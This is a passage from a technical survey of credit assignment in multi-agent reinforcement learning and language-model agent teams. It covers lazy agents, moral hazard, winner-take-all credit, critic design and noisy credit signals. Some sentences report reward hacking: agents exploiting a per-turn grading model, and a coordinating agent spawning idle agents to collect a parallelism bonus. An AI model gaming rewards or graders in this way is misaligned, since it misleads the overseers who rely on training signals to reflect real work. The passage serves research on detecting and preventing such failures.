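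They add that a short failure is penalised less than a long one, but their formula does the opposite, because dividing an advantage of −1 by two gives a larger penalty than dividing it by six. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how well the attempt is going. Suppose half of all attempts at a problem succeed. After an opening that leads to success 80% of the time, the average advantage is +0.6, so the division favours finishing quickly. After one that leads to success 20% of the time, it is −0.6, so the division favours carrying on. The division alone therefore can't explain why an agent would become lazy in every situation.

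The fix removes the division and adds a small bonus for influence, averaged over similar steps from different attempts so that it depends less on wording. The printed formula has the opposite sign, probably by mistake, and would reward steps without influence. The fix also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and adds a separate reward for restarts that help.

With the repair, both agents' influence grew and training remained stable. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.3%. Restoring the division lowered the score to 47.9%, removing the influence bonus lowered it to 45.3%, and removing the restarts lowered it to 50.6%. All three scores are above ReMA's 42.6%. But the repair changed several things at once, including extra supervised training on examples of restarts, so these results don't prove that laziness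 caused the collapse. Scoring each turn with a separate grading model worsened training, which collapsed within about 30 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this collapse to agents exploiting the grader.

### Effort that costs the agent more than it gains

So far, the agents' objectives have matched the team's. Holmström's economic theory of moral hazard in teams deals with agents whose objectives don't. If an effort costs an agent $c$ and is worth $\Delta Y$ to the team, and the agent receives a share $\alpha$ of that value, there is a conflict whenever

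$$\alpha\,\Delta Y<c<\Delta Y$$

The team wants the effort, but the agent does better without it.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game around this conflict. An agent can answer a question of its own for 0.35 points, or give that up and pay a query cost $k$ to discover a danger facing its partner. In one experiment, scripted partners guaranteed that a query would lead to team success, worth 1 point in total. The query then pays for the agent only if its share exceeds

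$$\alpha^*=0.35+k$$

With a query penalty of 0.10 points, the agent gains from querying only if it receives more than 45% of the team's point. At 40%, it loses 0.05 points by querying, although the team as a whole gains 0.55.

Malenfant tested five models on 3,015 decisions each. Three of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra, switched to querying close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 to 0.030. Sol never queried just below the boundary and always did just above it. Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lost it points, even though it had correctly worked out which choice earned more. The models were responding to stated payoffs, so the results don't show how training on those incentives would change them.

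Giving every agent the whole team's score, including all penalties, avoids a conflict between each agent's reward and the team's. A designer can reintroduce that conflict by penalizing each agent for the amount of text it writes while splitting the reward for a correct answer. The agent that checks everyone's work then takes the full penalty for checking but gets only part of the resulting reward. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) similarly reports that changing which agent receives credit for intermediate steps can determine whether cooperation emerges, even when the team's total reward is fixed.

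### Paying only the agent whose answer is chosen

Winner-take-all looks like an obvious way to stop idle agents from collecting rewards, but it can strengthen the wrong agent even when everyone is working. For the router that picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time, Ben-Gal and Tong compare agent 1's pay with its contribution, meaning the change in the team's average reward compared with having agent 2 alone:

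| Correct answers | Team's average reward | Agent 1's pay | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agent 2 only | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, agent 1's reward is its own contribution plus the amount it takes from agent 2. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1 does real damage but loses no reward.

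The theorem behind the table concerns the gradient. Let $U_j$ be agent $j$'s average pay. Because someone receives every reward, the team's average reward is $J=\sum_j U_j$. Winner-take-all makes agent $i$ follow the gradient of its own pay:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}U_i=\nabla_{\theta_i}J-\nabla_{\theta_i}\sum_{j\neq i}U_j$$

The last term is the bias. It favours any change that lowers what the other agents earn.

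Suppose a router picks between answers from two agents, and only the agent it picks can earn a reward (winner-take-all). Agent 2 is right 90% of the time. Agent 1 can write in a careful style or a showy one. Its careful answers are right 60% of the time and get picked 50% of the time, while its showy answers are right 50% of the time and get picked 80% of the time. Switching to the showy style raises agent 1's average reward from 0.30 to 0.40, but lowers agent 2's from 0.45 to 0.18 and the team's from 0.75 to 0.58. Winner-take-all therefore trains agent 1 out of the careful style, whereas shared reward would on average favour keeping it.

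### Finding out who contributed

The team's score may not show that any of this has happened. ReMA's average score rose during training even as the reasoning agent's influence was disappearing. In Ben-Gal and Tong's example, two agents each flip a coin, and the team's scores look alike whichever coin determines them. But knowing how agent 1's coin landed raises or lowers the expected reward by 0.5 if that coin determines the score, and doesn't change it if agent 2's coin does.

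Measuring each agent's contribution requires a record of its actions, and even then one number per agent may not be enough. Suppose two agents earn 1 together and nothing apart. If each agent's credit equals what it earns alone, the credits add up to 0 instead of 1. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that fixed credits can account for the value of every possible subteam only if the agents never interact, because otherwise an agent's contribution depends on who else is present.

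### When one active agent is enough

An idle agent is at fault only if the team would do better, now or after some practice, with that agent doing something else. In Checkers, one of Sunehag and colleagues' tasks, the team earns 10 points for each apple the first player eats but only 1 for each apple the second player eats. Eating a lemon loses the team 10 points if the first player does it but only 1 if the second does. The second player should therefore eat the lemons that block the way and then leave the apples to the first player.

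Rewarding agents for appearing active can create a different problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists free-riding under shared reward as a recurring failure in language-model teams. It also lists pseudo-parallelism, in which a coordinating agent earns a bonus for running agents in parallel and so starts extra agents that do no useful work.

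A shared reward doesn't always make agents idle. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents, with one acting as chief executive, able to hire and fire the others. All the agents used the same weights and received the same advantage, with no estimate of individual contributions. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and the share of attempts in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. A time limit may have helped by making parallel work worthwhile. Zarov and colleagues didn't compare this with training that credits each agent separately, which might have worked better still.

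The trained organisations beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16, but they didn't help with coding. When a single agent was allowed to write as much text as the whole organisation, it achieved about four fifths of that gain, though it took about three times as long. A single active agent may be best for tasks that are hard to divide.

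Whether an idle step is harmless can also change with the task. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions for the model Muse Spark 1.1, optimizing only for game score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The dangerous option always had the highest visible value, so the agents could avoid it without asking. With the same instructions, success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern and to zero when the pattern was reversed.

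## How do one agent's errors spread through shared value estimates?

A teammate's failure lowers the reward in one episode. If the team shares a critic, the failure also changes the critic's estimates, which affect every agent's updates in later episodes. Wang, Han and colleagues argue in *DOP* (2020) that this can set off a vicious circle. They call it centralized-decentralized mismatch, because the centralized critic uses all the agents' observations and actions, while each agent's decentralized policy uses only that agent's observations.

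### One agent misses the landmark

In Wang and colleagues' Aggregation task, five agents have to gather at a landmark. The team earns 10 if they all get there, and −10 if they haven't after 25 time steps. Suppose one agent is already there and each of the other four arrives with probability $p$, independently of the rest. The expected reward is then

$$10\,p^4-10\,(1-p^4)=20\,p^4-10$$

This is negative unless $p$ exceeds about 0.84. If the others each arrive 90% of the time, being at the landmark is worth 3.1. At 80% it is worth −1.8, and at 70% −5.2. The circle runs as follows:

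1. One agent explores or gets worse, and starts to miss the landmark.
2. The joint critic learns that episodes now tend to fail, so the average value of going to the landmark turns negative.
3. When a teammate goes to the landmark, the policy gradient multiplies this negative value by the direction that makes going more probable, so going becomes less probable.
4. The teammates miss the landmark more often too, and the critic's values fall further.

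The evidence that joint critics can damage a working policy is fairly direct. In Aggregation, over 12 random seeds, the methods with joint critics found rewarding configurations and then quickly diverged. Wang and colleagues also report that COMA, a policy-gradient method with a joint critic, can diverge after learning a near-optimal policy. On the StarCraft II map so_many_baneling, COMA's policies degenerated after 2 million steps. A version of their own method that differs from COMA only in the structure of its critic stayed stable. This suggests that the critic caused the problem, but it doesn't show which property of the critic was responsible.

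### A critic with a part for each agent

Wang and colleagues' critic is a weighted form of the additive decomposition that Sunehag and colleagues used:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf a)=\sum_i k_i(\boldsymbol\tau)\,Q_i(\boldsymbol\tau,a_i)+b(\boldsymbol\tau)$$

Here $\boldsymbol\tau$ is everything the agents have observed and done so far, and the weights $k_i$ cannot be negative. To get agent $i$'s advantage, the method subtracts the average over the agent's own possible actions. The teammates' parts then cancel:

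$$A_i=k_i(\boldsymbol\tau)\Big[Q_i(\boldsymbol\tau,a_i)-\sum_x\pi_i(x\mid\tau_i)\,Q_i(\boldsymbol\tau,x)\Big]$$

A teammate's blunder at the same step therefore can't turn the agent's update from positive to negative.

A sum is less accurate, though, because it can't represent an all-or-nothing reward. Suppose Aggregation were a single decision and every agent went to the landmark 80% of the time. The best additive fit would predict 4.7 points when all five agents arrive, −3.4 when one is missing and −36 when none arrive. The true values are 10, −10 and −10.

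But the agents only need to rank their own actions correctly. Wang and colleagues prove that a fully trained decomposed critic ranks each agent's actions correctly by their value averaged over the teammates' actions. They tested the critic in a game where three agents have 14 actions each, and one of the 2,744 combinations earns 10 while the rest earn −10. The decomposed critic's values were less accurate than those of COMA and MADDPG, the joint-critic method of Lowe and colleagues, but its updates varied much less and its agents did better.

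Ranking actions by that average does not remove action shadowing, and neither do Sunehag and colleagues' additive values. In *TAPE*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built three small games with large penalties for failed coordination, and the decomposed critic did much worse than COMA in them. They attribute this to agents ignoring each other's interests. They also argue that higher-variance updates help a team explore, so some of the noise from teammates may be useful.

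A nonlinear combination of the agents' parts can represent more kinds of reward. However, Wang, Deng and Ren (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* that it also makes each agent's update depend on its teammates again, which brings back the mismatch.

### Does a negative value drive agents away?

The argument for the circle leaves out the agent's other option. Going to the landmark may be worth −1.8, but staying away is worth −10. A policy-gradient learner sometimes samples staying away, and the update then lowers the probability of that choice much more strongly than it does for going to the landmark.

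The table shows the advantages in the single-decision version of Aggregation, with every agent arriving 80% of the time and all critics as accurate as their structure allows. COMA's baseline averages the critic's estimates over the agent's own possible actions, holding its teammates' actions fixed. The last two rows use the same one-parameter policy as the earlier two-agent example.

| What happens | Probability | Joint critic, average score as baseline | Joint critic, COMA's baseline | Decomposed critic |
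|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent arrives, all teammates arrive | 0.33 | +13.4 | +4 | +1.6 |
| Agent arrives, a teammate doesn't | 0.47 | −6.6 | 0 | +1.6 |
| Agent stays away, all teammates arrive | 0.08 | −6.6 | −16 | −6.6 |
| Agent stays away, and so does a teammate | 0.12 | −6.6 | 0 | −6.6 |
| **Average change in the agent's parameter** | | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| **Variance of that change** | | 7.0 | 11.9 | 3.9 |

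All three critics make arriving more probable, by the same amount on average. Even with no baseline, the average would be 1.31. A negative value alone therefore doesn't drive agents away from the landmark, and the remaining problem is noise. With the average score as baseline, an agent that arrives is penalised 59% of the time. COMA's baseline removes those penalties, because when a teammate is missing the team loses 10 points whatever the agent does. COMA's updates still vary the most, because they are concentrated in the rounds where this agent alone decides the result.

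COMA's baseline leaves some undeserved penalties. In an example from Lou and colleagues, agents A and B earn 2 if both play x and 0 if neither does. They lose 4 if only A plays x, and 1 if only B does. When B doesn't play x, A would have done better not to play it either, so A's x gets an advantage of $-4\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the probability that A plays its other action. When B does play x, A's x gets $+3\epsilon$. A's average advantage for x is positive as long as B plays x more than 57% of the time, so B's occasional errors won't make a nearly optimal pair unlearn x if the learning steps are small.

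MADDPG fits the original account even less well, although it was among the joint-critic methods that Wang and colleagues compared with theirs on this family of tasks. It moves each agent's action in the direction that increases the critic's value fastest. Lowering the critic's values by 10 points everywhere would not change these updates. Divergence in such a method more likely comes from noise or errors in what the critic has learned.

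### The same average with more noise

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version of this result. They compare a centralized critic, which reads every agent's history and action, with decentralized critics, each of which reads only its own agent's. Once fully trained, agent $i$'s own critic equals the centralized critic's average over everything the agent can't see:

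$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb E\big[Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\mid h_i,a_i\big]$$

Here $h_i$ is the agent's history and $\mathbf h$ is the set of all histories. The gradient term $\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$ depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$, so the expected gradient is the same whether the averaging happens inside the critic or over many policy updates. But a centralized critic gives at least as much variance, because each update uses the value of one particular combination.

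In the breakfast game, one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other pairs earn nothing. If the partner chooses at random, a decentralized critic always values cereal at 1.5 and pickles at 0.5. A centralized critic values cereal at 3 when the partner picks milk and at 0 when the partner picks vodka, each of which happens half the time.

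Because the averages are equal, a centralized critic can't prevent action shadowing either. In the climbing game, Lyu and colleagues ran each kind of critic 50 times, and both led the agents to play c for 5 points. A single controller choosing both actions always found the pair worth 11. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a case where the policies had centralized information too. Each agent's action still came from a separate probability distribution, and the agents settled on the action worth 7. The paper suggests that updating each agent's probabilities separately may be the reason.

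Averaging can do harm even when the average contains no errors. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) gives an example in which the exact gradient lowers both agents' probabilities of an action whenever each plays it less than a third of the time. A simple game with that threshold pays 1 if both agents act, −1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If they act with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is $3pq-p-q$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $3q-1$, which is negative when $q<1/3$.

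The literature uses "centralized-decentralized mismatch" for both problems. *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines it as action shadowing, in which the best action's value, averaged over teammates' behaviour, falls below another action's. The proposed remedy replaces each joint value $Q$ with a multiple of $e^{\alpha Q}$, which exaggerates the best outcomes much as the risk-seeking rule does. For the climbing game under random play, the paper's theorem guarantees the right ranking if $\alpha$ is above 0.27. The other problem is the noise in the Aggregation table, which a less variable critic reduces.

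How much the noise matters depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues found similar performance with both kinds of critic in most of their tests, which usually had 20 runs per method. In one exception, two agents had to open the same door, with treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other, and they could listen first to find out which was which. Opening the treasure door together brought a reward of 20, while opening different doors brought a penalty of 100. Agents trained with a centralized critic settled on a door in advance and opened it without listening, and they did worse than agents trained with decentralized critics. In another task, agents had to catch a moving target at the same moment, and the centralized critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12.

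*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) found evidence in favour of joint critics in a different setting, where the trainer controls only some of the agents on a team. A critic that took input from the whole team did at least as well as one that took input from only the controlled agents in every combination of game and algorithm, and significantly better in many. This suggests that what a critic learns from seeing more of the team can outweigh the extra noise. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the comparison didn't include critics that take input from a single agent.

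### Errors that travel backwards

The theorem assumes exact critics, but a real critic is always partly wrong. Most critics learn by bootstrapping, training each estimate on the next one. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the critic moves its estimate $V(s)$ towards $r+\gamma V(s')$. This lets it learn before the episode ends, but an error in one estimate spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

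Suppose that three agents act in turn, like runners in a relay, and the team earns 10 if all three do their part. They have been succeeding every time, so the critic values all three stages at 10. Then the third agent fails once, and after that everyone succeeds again. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no discount, the agents receive these advantages, each computed as the change in estimated value plus any reward:

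| Episode | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third agent fails | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| First success afterwards | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Second success | −2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Third success | −1.25 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Fourth success | 0 | +1.25 | +0.63 |

The first agent did nothing wrong in any episode, but it receives penalties two and three episodes after the failure, while the team is winning. The agent that failed gets credit for the recovery. In this example the error fades, and a lower learning rate would reduce its initial size.

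Errors can last longer if the policies keep changing, because the value estimates then partly reflect policies the agents no longer follow. Lyu and colleagues note that bootstrapping from such outdated values can compound the bias. This affects a centralized critic less. In the breakfast game, its value for cereal with milk stays at 3, whereas a decentralized critic's value for cereal has to rise from 1.5 to 3 as the partner learns to choose milk. Lyu and colleagues therefore expect a centralized critic to have less bias in practice but more variance. In their tests, stable policy updates seemed to matter more than stable values.

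Many joint critics take the true state of the environment as input instead of the agents' histories, which can also make their value estimates wrong. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this can bias the policy gradient when agents see only part of the state. In the tiger task, listening doesn't move the tiger, so the state stays the same. A critic given only the state therefore assigns the same value whether or not the team has listened, and its estimates leave out the benefit of listening. Giving the critic both the state and the histories removes the bias but increases the variance.

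Stored data creates a further problem because the agents that generated it were following earlier policies. Many methods keep old episodes in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly to reduce the number of new episodes they need. The standard correction weights each sample by the joint action's current probability divided by its probability under the earlier policies, which is a product of one ratio per agent. If an agent has moved from choosing evenly between two actions to choosing one of them 75% of the time, its ratio is 1.5 or 0.5, with a variance of 0.25. The product has a variance of 8.3 for ten such agents and about 410 for 27.

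Another correction for old data averages the critic's values over every combination of actions the agents might take under their current policies. With a joint critic, that takes $20^{10}$ terms, or about 10 trillion, on one StarCraft map with ten agents. Wang and colleagues' decomposed critic needs only about 200, because it can average each agent's part separately. With this correction, their method performed much better with stored episodes than without them.

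### Values that grow without limit

Each pass through the critic shrinks the error in the relay, but under some conditions each pass enlarges it. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* gives a two-state example of this with additive values.

A simpler case, which also diverges when the discount factor is above 0.8, shows why. Two agents have two actions each. Three of the four joint actions leave the team where it is, and the fourth leads to a dead end worth nothing. There are no rewards, so every true value is zero, but the current estimate is some positive number $V$. The training targets are then $\gamma V$ for three joint actions and 0 for the fourth. If all four are equally common in the data, the best additive fit is

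| | Second agent's action 1 | Second agent's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent's action 1** | $1.25\,\gamma V$ | $0.75\,\gamma V$ |
| **First agent's action 2** | $0.75\,\gamma V$ | $0.25\,\gamma V$ |

The fit is too high in the top left corner because it can't lower one cell without changing the others. Q-learning then takes the highest value as its next estimate, so $V$ becomes $1.25\,\gamma V$. With $\gamma=0.9$, it grows by 12.5% each round and is about 360 times as large after 50 rounds.

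The data can prevent this. If each agent plays action 2 with probability $q$, the factor is $(1+q^2)\,\gamma$. When agents nearly always play action 1, with $q=0.05$, the factor is 0.902 and the error dies out. Similarly, *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* proves that, if the data come from the current policy with little enough exploration, additive Q-learning has at least one stable set of values that yields the best policy. Learning that starts from other values may not reach this set.

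The researchers also trained agents on nine StarCraft II maps using only stored episodes, all from earlier training runs of the additive method. The additive method itself learned poorly from these episodes, while QPLEX and QTRAN, two methods that can represent more kinds of joint value, did well. The paper proves that a method converges to the optimum from any starting point if it can represent every value function in which the agents' separate best choices form the best joint action. The proof requires data covering every joint action, and enough information in each agent's observation to work out the state.

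Greater flexibility doesn't prevent overestimation. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the available actions, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Pan, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how quickly this worsens with team size. If every joint action's estimate is drawn at random between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, the highest estimate for $n$ agents with $K$ actions each averages $K^n/(K^n+1)$. With five actions, that is 0.83 for one agent, 0.96 for two and 0.99 for three. Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant excess at every step could build up to 99 times its size.

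Pan and colleagues observed severe overestimation in QMIX, a method that combines the agents' values through a neural network in which raising any agent's value can never lower the total. In a task where three predators had to surround a faster prey, QMIX's value estimates grew without bound and the team's performance collapsed. The combining network made the overestimation worse because its weights kept growing during training. If three agents each overestimate by 0.1 and the network doubles each value, the total is too high by 0.6. That total becomes the target for all three agents, so one agent's overestimate raises its teammates' values too.

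Fixes from single-agent learning did not stop the growth. Keeping two estimates for each agent and using the lower one slowed the rise in the agents' values, but the network's amplification still increased. Penalizing the amplification held it down early in training, but the agents' values grew instead. Combining the two fixes also failed.

What worked was tying the estimates to rewards the team had really earned. Pan and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

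$$\lambda\,\big(Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf a)-R\big)^2$$

Here $R$ is the discounted reward that followed in the stored episode. They show that the penalty is equivalent to mixing $R$ into the training target with a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. In the dead-end example, the penalty divides the growth factor by $1+\lambda$, so any $\lambda$ above 0.125 stops the growth at $\gamma=0.9$. Their full method also replaces the maximum with a weighted average over joint actions close to the best one. Over five seeds, it avoided the collapse in predator-prey and learned stably in three other simulated tasks. The penalty strength $\lambda$ needs tuning. Performance still fell when it was too small, and learning slowed when it was too large, probably in part because the stored rewards come from older and weaker policies.

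Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, also average over joint actions that differ from the best one in a single agent's choice. They give more weight to choices with similar predicted effects. For independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the overestimate is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2N\ln|\mathcal A|}$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions each has. With ten actions, the limit is 2.1 times $\sigma$ for one agent and 6.8 times for ten. In practice the errors aren't independent, because a factored critic builds every joint value from the same few parts.

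The table gives median final win rates over five seeds on five of the eight StarCraft II maps they used:

| Map | QMIX | QMIX with Pan and colleagues' method | QMIX with QSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 97.9% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 69.4% | 84.4% | 96.6% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 76.0% | 16.5% | 97.9% |
| MMM2 | 38.3% | 72.4% | 75.6% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 15.0% | 0.4% | 57.1% |

QSIM's estimates were also closer than QMIX's to the rewards the teams later earned. Some reduction in the estimates was certain, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. Even a plain average without the similarity weights beat QMIX. These final win rates show that overestimation hurts team performance, but not that QMIX lost anything it had already learned on these maps. The predator-prey collapse is better evidence of that kind of loss.

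## Can a poor credit signal by itself make a working language-model agent worse?

A credit signal that is right on average can still damage a policy, because the learner takes a series of noisy steps, and a step in the wrong direction can harm the policy more than an equal step in the right direction helps it. Ben-Gal and Tong trained copies of language-model agents that differed only in their credit signal. At one learning rate, four of the ten copies with the noisiest signal ended up performing well below the untrained model, but none did at half that rate.

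### How large a step the noise allows

Suppose that moving the parameters by some distance changes the gradient of the expected reward $J$ by at most $L$ times that distance. After a step of size $\alpha$ along an update $u$, the expected reward is then at least

$$J(\theta+\alpha u)\;\ge\;J(\theta)+\alpha\,\nabla J\cdot u-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\,\|u\|^2$$

The last term is the most that curvature can take away. If the update equals the true gradient on average, the average gain is at least $\alpha\|\nabla J\|^2-\tfrac{L\alpha^2}{2}\mathbb E\|u\|^2$. This is positive whenever

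$$\alpha\;<\;\frac{2\,\|\nabla J\|^2}{L\;\mathbb E\|u\|^2}$$

The mean squared update $\mathbb E\|u\|^2$ is the squared norm of the gradient plus the variance of the update. Noise raises the variance without changing the average update, so it lowers the largest learning rate that is guaranteed to help.

For the team of coin-flippers described earlier, in which each agent acts well half the time, the limit is about $20.8/n$ for a team of $n$. It falls from about 7 with three agents to about 0.2 with 101.

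The limit on the learning rate also tightens as an agent improves. Suppose one agent in the team of 101 acts well 99% of the time, while its teammates still choose at random. Its gradient is now almost zero, but its teammates' choices add as much noise as before, so the guaranteed limit drops to 0.008. The formula assumes the worst curvature everywhere, and in practice learning rates up to about 0.08 still help on average. At 0.2, which was safe at the start, the average update still points in the right direction, but updates slightly raise the failure rate on average, from 1% to 1.003%. This happens because a push away from the good action now raises the failure rate more than an equal push toward it lowers it. The loss from one update is tiny, but it can add up over a training run.

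Language-model training usually uses AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by its recent root-mean-square size. Because of this division, added noise doesn't lengthen the steps, but it makes up a larger share of each one. By a rough calculation, the safe learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the mean squared update, rather than to the mean squared update itself.

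### How noisy different credit signals are

Ben-Gal and Tong measured this noise in teams of three Llama-3.2-3B agents solving GSM8K problems. A router learned to pick one agent's answer, and only that answer was graded. They tested three separately trained teams on three lists of problems, both early in training and at the end. The table shows each signal's mean squared update divided by that of shared reward on the same answers.

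| Credit signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1 | 1 |
| Winner-take-all (biased) | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Estimated contribution | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Exact contribution | 0.26 | 0.48 |

An agent's contribution here is the team's reward minus what the router would have delivered without that agent. To know it exactly, the trainer would have to grade every answer. The estimate fills the gaps with a learned prediction $\hat\mu_j$ of the reward for agent $j$'s answer, and corrects the prediction whenever the router picks that answer:

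$$\hat g_j=\hat\mu_j+\frac{\mathbf 1\{j\text{ picked}\}}{p_j}\,(G-\hat\mu_j)$$

Dividing by $p_j$, the probability of being picked, makes the estimate right on average, but it also causes the noise. Suppose the router picks agent 1 in 98% of cases and agents 2 and 3 in 1% each. Without agent 1, it would choose about equally between the other two. So when it picks agent 2, any error in the prediction for agent 2's answer is multiplied by 0.5/0.01, or 50, in agent 1's baseline. At update 150, the updates of the agent that the router picked most often were 39 times as noisy as under shared reward, while those of the other two were 4.1 and 2.4 times as noisy.

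The hybrid signal leaves out this division. It predicts an answer's reward from the share of other answers to the same problem that reach the same number, so the prediction needs no training. The signal was less noisy than shared reward for every team at both stages, though only barely for the agent the router favoured (0.93 at the end).

The hybrid signal loses its advantage over shared reward under GRPO. When Ben-Gal and Tong standardised the signals as GRPO does, the hybrid was 1.92 times as noisy as shared reward. Standardising gives all signals the same scale, so it scales a low-variance signal back up. Their results on noise therefore apply to a plain policy gradient, and a team trained with GRPO may not benefit from the hybrid.

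### Three agents: no clear effect

Lower noise did not improve training in teams of three. Over seven runs of 500 updates per signal, average accuracy on the test problems rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid and 3.4 with the estimated contribution. All four predictions Ben-Gal and Tong had committed to beforehand failed. After five runs, the hybrid seemed to beat the estimated contribution by 2.9 points (p = 0.007), but the difference disappeared after the two further runs they had planned.

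One of those two runs contains an unusually well-documented case of unlearning. An agent trained with the hybrid signal solved 51.3% of the test problems before training, 54.1% after 250 updates and 22.2% after 500. Its largest update came at step 268, on a problem it had answered wrongly in all four attempts. From about step 270, the share of its answers that lacked the required final line rose from about 2% to between 50% and 60%.

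This agent had the least noisy of the three signals. Training with the estimated contribution produced updates more than ten times as large as this agent's largest, and they caused no collapse. At this learning rate, the amount of noise did not predict which agent would fail.

### Nine agents: more noise, more collapses

Noise from teammates grows with team size, so Ben-Gal and Tong moved to teams of nine and again committed to their predictions, test and thresholds before collecting data. Three of the nine agents stayed untrained. The other six were three copies of an agent prompted to write equations first and three copies of one prompted to list quantities first. Copies in the same role started with identical weights and saw the same problems, the same selected answers and the same rewards. In each role, one copy learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all credit and one from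 an estimate of its own contribution.

The router picked one of the nine answers at random. This removes winner-take-all's bias, because nothing an agent writes can change its chance of selection. It also keeps the division by $p_j$ harmless, since $p_j$ is always 1/9. All three signals therefore had the same average update and differed only in noise. Relative to shared reward, the mean squared update was about 0.3 for winner-take-all and 0.09 for the contribution estimate. (With three agents and the same kind of router, the contribution estimate's figure was about 0.4.)

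The table shows the average change in accuracy after 500 updates, in percentage points. It also shows how many copies collapsed, meaning they finished more than 5 points below the untrained agent.

| Learning rate | Teams | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution estimate | Collapsed: shared | Collapsed: winner-take-all | Collapsed: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
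| 10⁻⁵ | 5 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The untrained agents solved 61.3% and 55.7% of the problems, so a fall of 58.4 points means that the copies could solve almost none.

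The registered test covered the three lowest rates. At those rates, the copy with the contribution estimate beat the copy with shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, by 8.8 points on average (p = 0.000075). It beat the winner-take-all copy in 21 of 30, which is not enough to rule out chance (p = 0.071).

At the lowest learning rate, noise only slowed learning. Shared reward produced almost no gain, but it caused no collapses. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, the contribution estimate had its best result, while shared reward did serious harm. Shared reward led to four collapses at that rate and the contribution estimate to none, but these counts are small. The average accuracy difference of 20 points also has a wide 95% interval (−2.9 to 43) because it comes from only five teams. The next higher rate supports the same reading, with a gap of 37.7 points (12.1 to 63.4), but half of the copies trained on the less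 noisy contribution estimate also collapsed.

The effect is roughly as large as the theory predicts. Under AdamW, a signal with about a twelfth of the mean squared update should allow a learning rate about 3.4 times as high. The best rate for the contribution estimate was twice the best rate for shared reward, though each rate tested was double the one before.

A poor credit signal can therefore make a language model worse even when the signal is unbiased and the model's teammates do not change, since twins had the same teammates. But the noise did this only when the learning rate was too high for it. The setting was also simple. The agents never read each other's work, and the training used neither GRPO's standardisation nor a cap on gradient size, a common safeguard against single large updates.

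### Pooled statistics for unlike agents

In teams trained with GRPO, standardising the rewards can enlarge some agents' updates. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, studied teams in which agents act at different times and some act more often than others. GRPO standardises the reward for every output using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards in the group of attempts. But an agent that acts mostly in difficult attempts receives a different set of rewards. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over agent $k$'s own outputs, so that an attempt in which it acted three times counts three times.

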